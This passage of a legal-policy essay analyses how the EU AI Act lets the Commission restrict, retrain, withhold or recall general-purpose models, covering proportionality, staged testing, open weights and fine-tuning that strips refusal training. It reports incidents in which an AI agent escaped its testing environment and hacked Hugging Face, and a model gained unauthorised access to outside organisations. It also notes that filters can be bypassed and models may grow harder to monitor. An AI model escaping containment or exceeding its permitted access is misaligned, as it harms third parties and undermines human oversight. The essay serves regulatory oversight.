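| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | 93(1)(c) | "Necessary and appropriate" | None |
| Impose a fine | 101 | The provider acted intentionally or negligently | None |

A "request" under Article 93 is effectively an order, because a provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

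Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can demand mitigation, such as a better filter, but doesn't expressly require one before the Commission takes the model off the market. Read literally, the article therefore requires less evidence for the harsher measure. Proportionality corrects this, since the Commission could hardly show that withdrawal was necessary without first finding out whether mitigation would be enough.

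The AI Office sent its first information requests three weeks after the enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

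Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked for more. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

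The safeguard that failed in the OpenAI case, a testing environment, was at the wrapper level. The Commission's early questions also focused on measures around the model. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, listed security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. A developer could address all three without changing the model's weights. The question about models that are harder to monitor could lead to changes in the model itself, because a developer that can no longer rely on monitoring needs another safeguard.

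Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Article 2(8) excludes testing and development before a model is placed on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin mentions think the Act therefore doesn't cover the incidents. But Article 55 expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development. One way to reconcile the two articles is to exempt models that are never placed on the market, but hold providers of marketed models responsible for how they developed them. No court has ruled on this. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can't use Article 93 against poor containment in a laboratory until the model is placed on the market.

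### Justifying an order to retrain

Suppose the Commission's evaluators find that a hosted model will give detailed help with a dangerous virus to anyone who spends a day getting past its filter. The Commission wants the developer to retrain the model on data without the relevant virology.

An order to retrain a model needs a legal basis. The term "mitigation measures" in Article 93(1)(b) is broad enough to include retraining, though a developer could argue that such an expensive demand needs clearer wording. The Commission must state its grounds and normally has to hear the developer before issuing the order.

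The aim of Article 55 matters even more. The article is concerned with danger to the public, so a model doesn't breach it by containing dangerous knowledge that nobody can get out. Copyright law and the GDPR, by contrast, can make it unlawful for the weights to contain certain material at all. Under Article 55 the developer can therefore always propose a filter instead of changing the model, whereas GEMA could refuse to accept a filter for its song lyrics.

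**Suitability.** The order would probably pass this test for virology, since experiments on small models show that cleaning the training data can keep specialised knowledge out. It might fail if the Commission were worried about hacking. A model breaks into computers with much the same skills it uses to write and repair software, so no set of documents teaches only hacking. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, training the model not to attack outsiders would be easier to defend than removing what it knows about security.

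To test necessity, the Commission would have to compare retraining to a stronger filter, to closer monitoring and to restricting biology questions to vetted scientists. It could do this in the "structured dialogue" that the Act lets the AI Office open before requesting a measure. If the developer offers commitments that address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. If the developer offers a tested filter as a less restrictive alternative, the Commission should explain why the filter falls short before requiring retraining.

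The comparison also depends on how long each measure takes. Assume that retraining costs €300 million and takes four months, and that the developer earns €100 million a month in the EU. If the model is too dangerous to leave running, the developer has to suspend it, and the total cost rises to €700 million. Only the suspension protects the public during those four months. If the developer can block all biology questions tomorrow and install a better filter in three weeks, retraining is necessary only if the new filter is still too weak. The Commission would do better to order the temporary block first and decide about retraining when it has results for the new filter.

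**Balancing.** The harm is catastrophic but unlikely, and nobody knows how unlikely. Suppose a successful attack would kill 10,000 people, and retraining would make one ten times less likely over the two years that the model remains in use:

| Yearly chance of an attack with the filter | Expected deaths avoided in two years | Retraining cost per death avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.8 | €167 million |
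| 1 in 1,000 | 18 | €17 million |
| 1 in 100 | 180 | €1.7 million |

When governments assess safety measures, they commonly value preventing a death at a few million euros. On that basis, retraining is clearly worthwhile at 1 in 100 and very hard to justify at 1 in 10,000. An expert might be unable to say which figure is closer to the truth. The precautionary principle lets the Commission act despite this uncertainty, but the Commission still needs more than conjecture, so the case may depend on the quality of its evaluation.

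A court would probably not review the decision very strictly, because the order mainly restricts the developer's freedom to conduct a business and depends on complex technical judgments. If the developer refuses to comply and is fined, the Court of Justice can review the penalty more fully, since Article 101 lets it cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### How much testing is proportionate

Proportionality also limits the testing that comes before an order. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), a paper from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, starts from the regulator's duty to keep its actions proportionate to their objectives. Evaluations should provide meaningful information about risk without overburdening providers, and the paper describes an opportunity to develop scientific methods for striking that balance.

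Testing in stages is one way to apply the idea. Suppose one filter in five is inadequate. A cheap automated test fails 60% of the inadequate filters and 10% of the good ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a filter which fails the test really is inadequate is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%

If a filter passes, the chance that it is bad falls to 10%. A failure would justify weeks of attacks by experts, but a pass might not, unless the possible harm was so severe that even a 10% chance was too high. The AI Act similarly lets the Commission evaluate a model for compliance only if the documents it has requested are insufficient.

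An order to retrain requires evidence that ordinary testing doesn't produce. Evaluators can measure how often the filter fails, but they can't compare it with a retrained model that doesn't exist yet. The Commission could ask for a pilot, in which the developer trains two small models, one with the suspect data and one without. By the rule of thumb above, training a model with one billion weights on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^20 operations, about 1/83,000 of the systemic-risk threshold. Training two would cost very little compared with retraining the full model. Small models may not predict exactly how a large one will behave, but a pilot that showed no benefit would be a good reason not to order full retraining.

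Evaluators also need to test the model with its filters off to measure the filters' effect. Article 92 lets the Commission request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The draft of the detailed rules also included the model's weights and hosting infrastructure, according to the law firm CMS. The final rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

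### Models with public weights

The AI Act exempts most open-weight models from some requirements. A developer that publishes the weights under a free licence, with information about the model's architecture and use, need not write the technical documentation that other providers must prepare for regulators and customers. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, whose developers must also meet every duty in Article 55.

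In principle, open and hosted models must then meet the same standard, which is that the remaining risk is acceptable. But filters, monitoring and account bans do little when the model runs on someone else's computer, so the developer of an open model can only build safeguards into the model itself, delay its release or not release it.

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can run the model as a hosted service for six months, see how people try to misuse it and correct the weights. If the model is good at finding flaws in software, companies with early access can also use the delay to repair their programs before attackers download it. The delay helps much less against a biological weapon, because nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine for an unknown disease that quickly. Delaying release is therefore an alternative to stronger measures for some risks, but only postpones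 others.

A regulator has good reason to insist on stronger evidence before a developer publishes a model's weights, mainly because a safeguard that fails can't be corrected afterwards. If a hosted model's filter fails, the developer can repair it, and the Commission can have the model withdrawn. The Act defines a system's recall as returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling it, and nobody can do this to private copies of published weights. The duty to track serious incidents is also harder to fulfil when the developer cannot see how people use the model.

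Defenders of openness reply that outside researchers find weaknesses that a company might miss or keep quiet about. Rosati and colleagues, for example, had to alter the weights of the *Deep Ignorance* models to show that cleaned models relearn faster than expected. Defenders also argue that open models protect privacy, since a hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to a company that monitors every request. They add that open models give European firms and universities an alternative to renting access from a few large foreign developers.

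Another reply is that if an equally dangerous model is already public, withholding a new one protects hardly anyone and still deprives people of its benefits. This is persuasive for a single release but dangerous as a general rule, because small increases compound. If ten successive models are each 10% more dangerous than the one before, the last is about 2.6 times as dangerous as the model that preceded the first, although no single developer added much. A regulator should therefore compare a new model with a fixed limit as well as with its predecessor.

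These benefits count when a court weighs an order not to publish, although they don't make a removable filter any more effective. Such an order restricts the developer's business and the freedom of scientific research, which Article 13 of the Charter protects. The Commission would have to consider whether the developer could instead release a version trained without the hazardous material, give vetted researchers access to the full model, or publish at a later date. One of these will usually be enough for a model that is dangerous only in one narrow field. If the danger comes from a general ability, such as planning and carrying out a cyberattack, cleaning the training data may not remove it, and withholding the weights might be the only measure that works.

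### When another firm modifies the model

A developer might publish a model it has carefully trained to refuse harmful requests, and another firm might fine-tune that model to refuse nothing and sell the result. Either company could be the "provider" on which the Act imposes duties, because the Act defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

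The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models give a rough criterion for when a firm that modifies a model becomes the provider of the new one. It does so if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Its duties then cover only what it changed.

This test works badly for safeguards because removing them takes far less compute than training a model. For a model at the systemic-risk threshold, a third of the training compute is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10^19 operations, some 55,000 times less, so a firm could remove the refusal training completely and stay far below the limit.

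The rules for high-risk systems handle this better. They define a "substantial modification" by its effect, as an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 25, a firm that makes such a change takes over the provider's duties. Deleting a filter that compliance depended on would qualify, even though it takes no computing power and leaves the weights untouched. The Commission could apply the same idea to general-purpose models by asking whether a modification removes a safeguard that the original risk assessment relied on.

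Until it does, much of the responsibility stays with the original developer. If the developer's safeguards must withstand fine-tuning attacks, as the Code requires of signatories, it can't dismiss a cheap and predictable modification as someone else's doing. It must also give firms that build on the model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits, which should include how it behaves without its filters.

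The original developer's responsibility must have limits, though. If a company spends millions of euros teaching a published model new and dangerous skills, the result is something the original developer could not have foreseen or prevented. A fair division would hold the original developer responsible for changes that are cheap and foreseeable at the time of release, and the modifying firm responsible for whatever it removes or adds. Both can be responsible for the same model, so a firm that sells a version without the safeguards could not avoid its duties by arguing that they were easy to remove.
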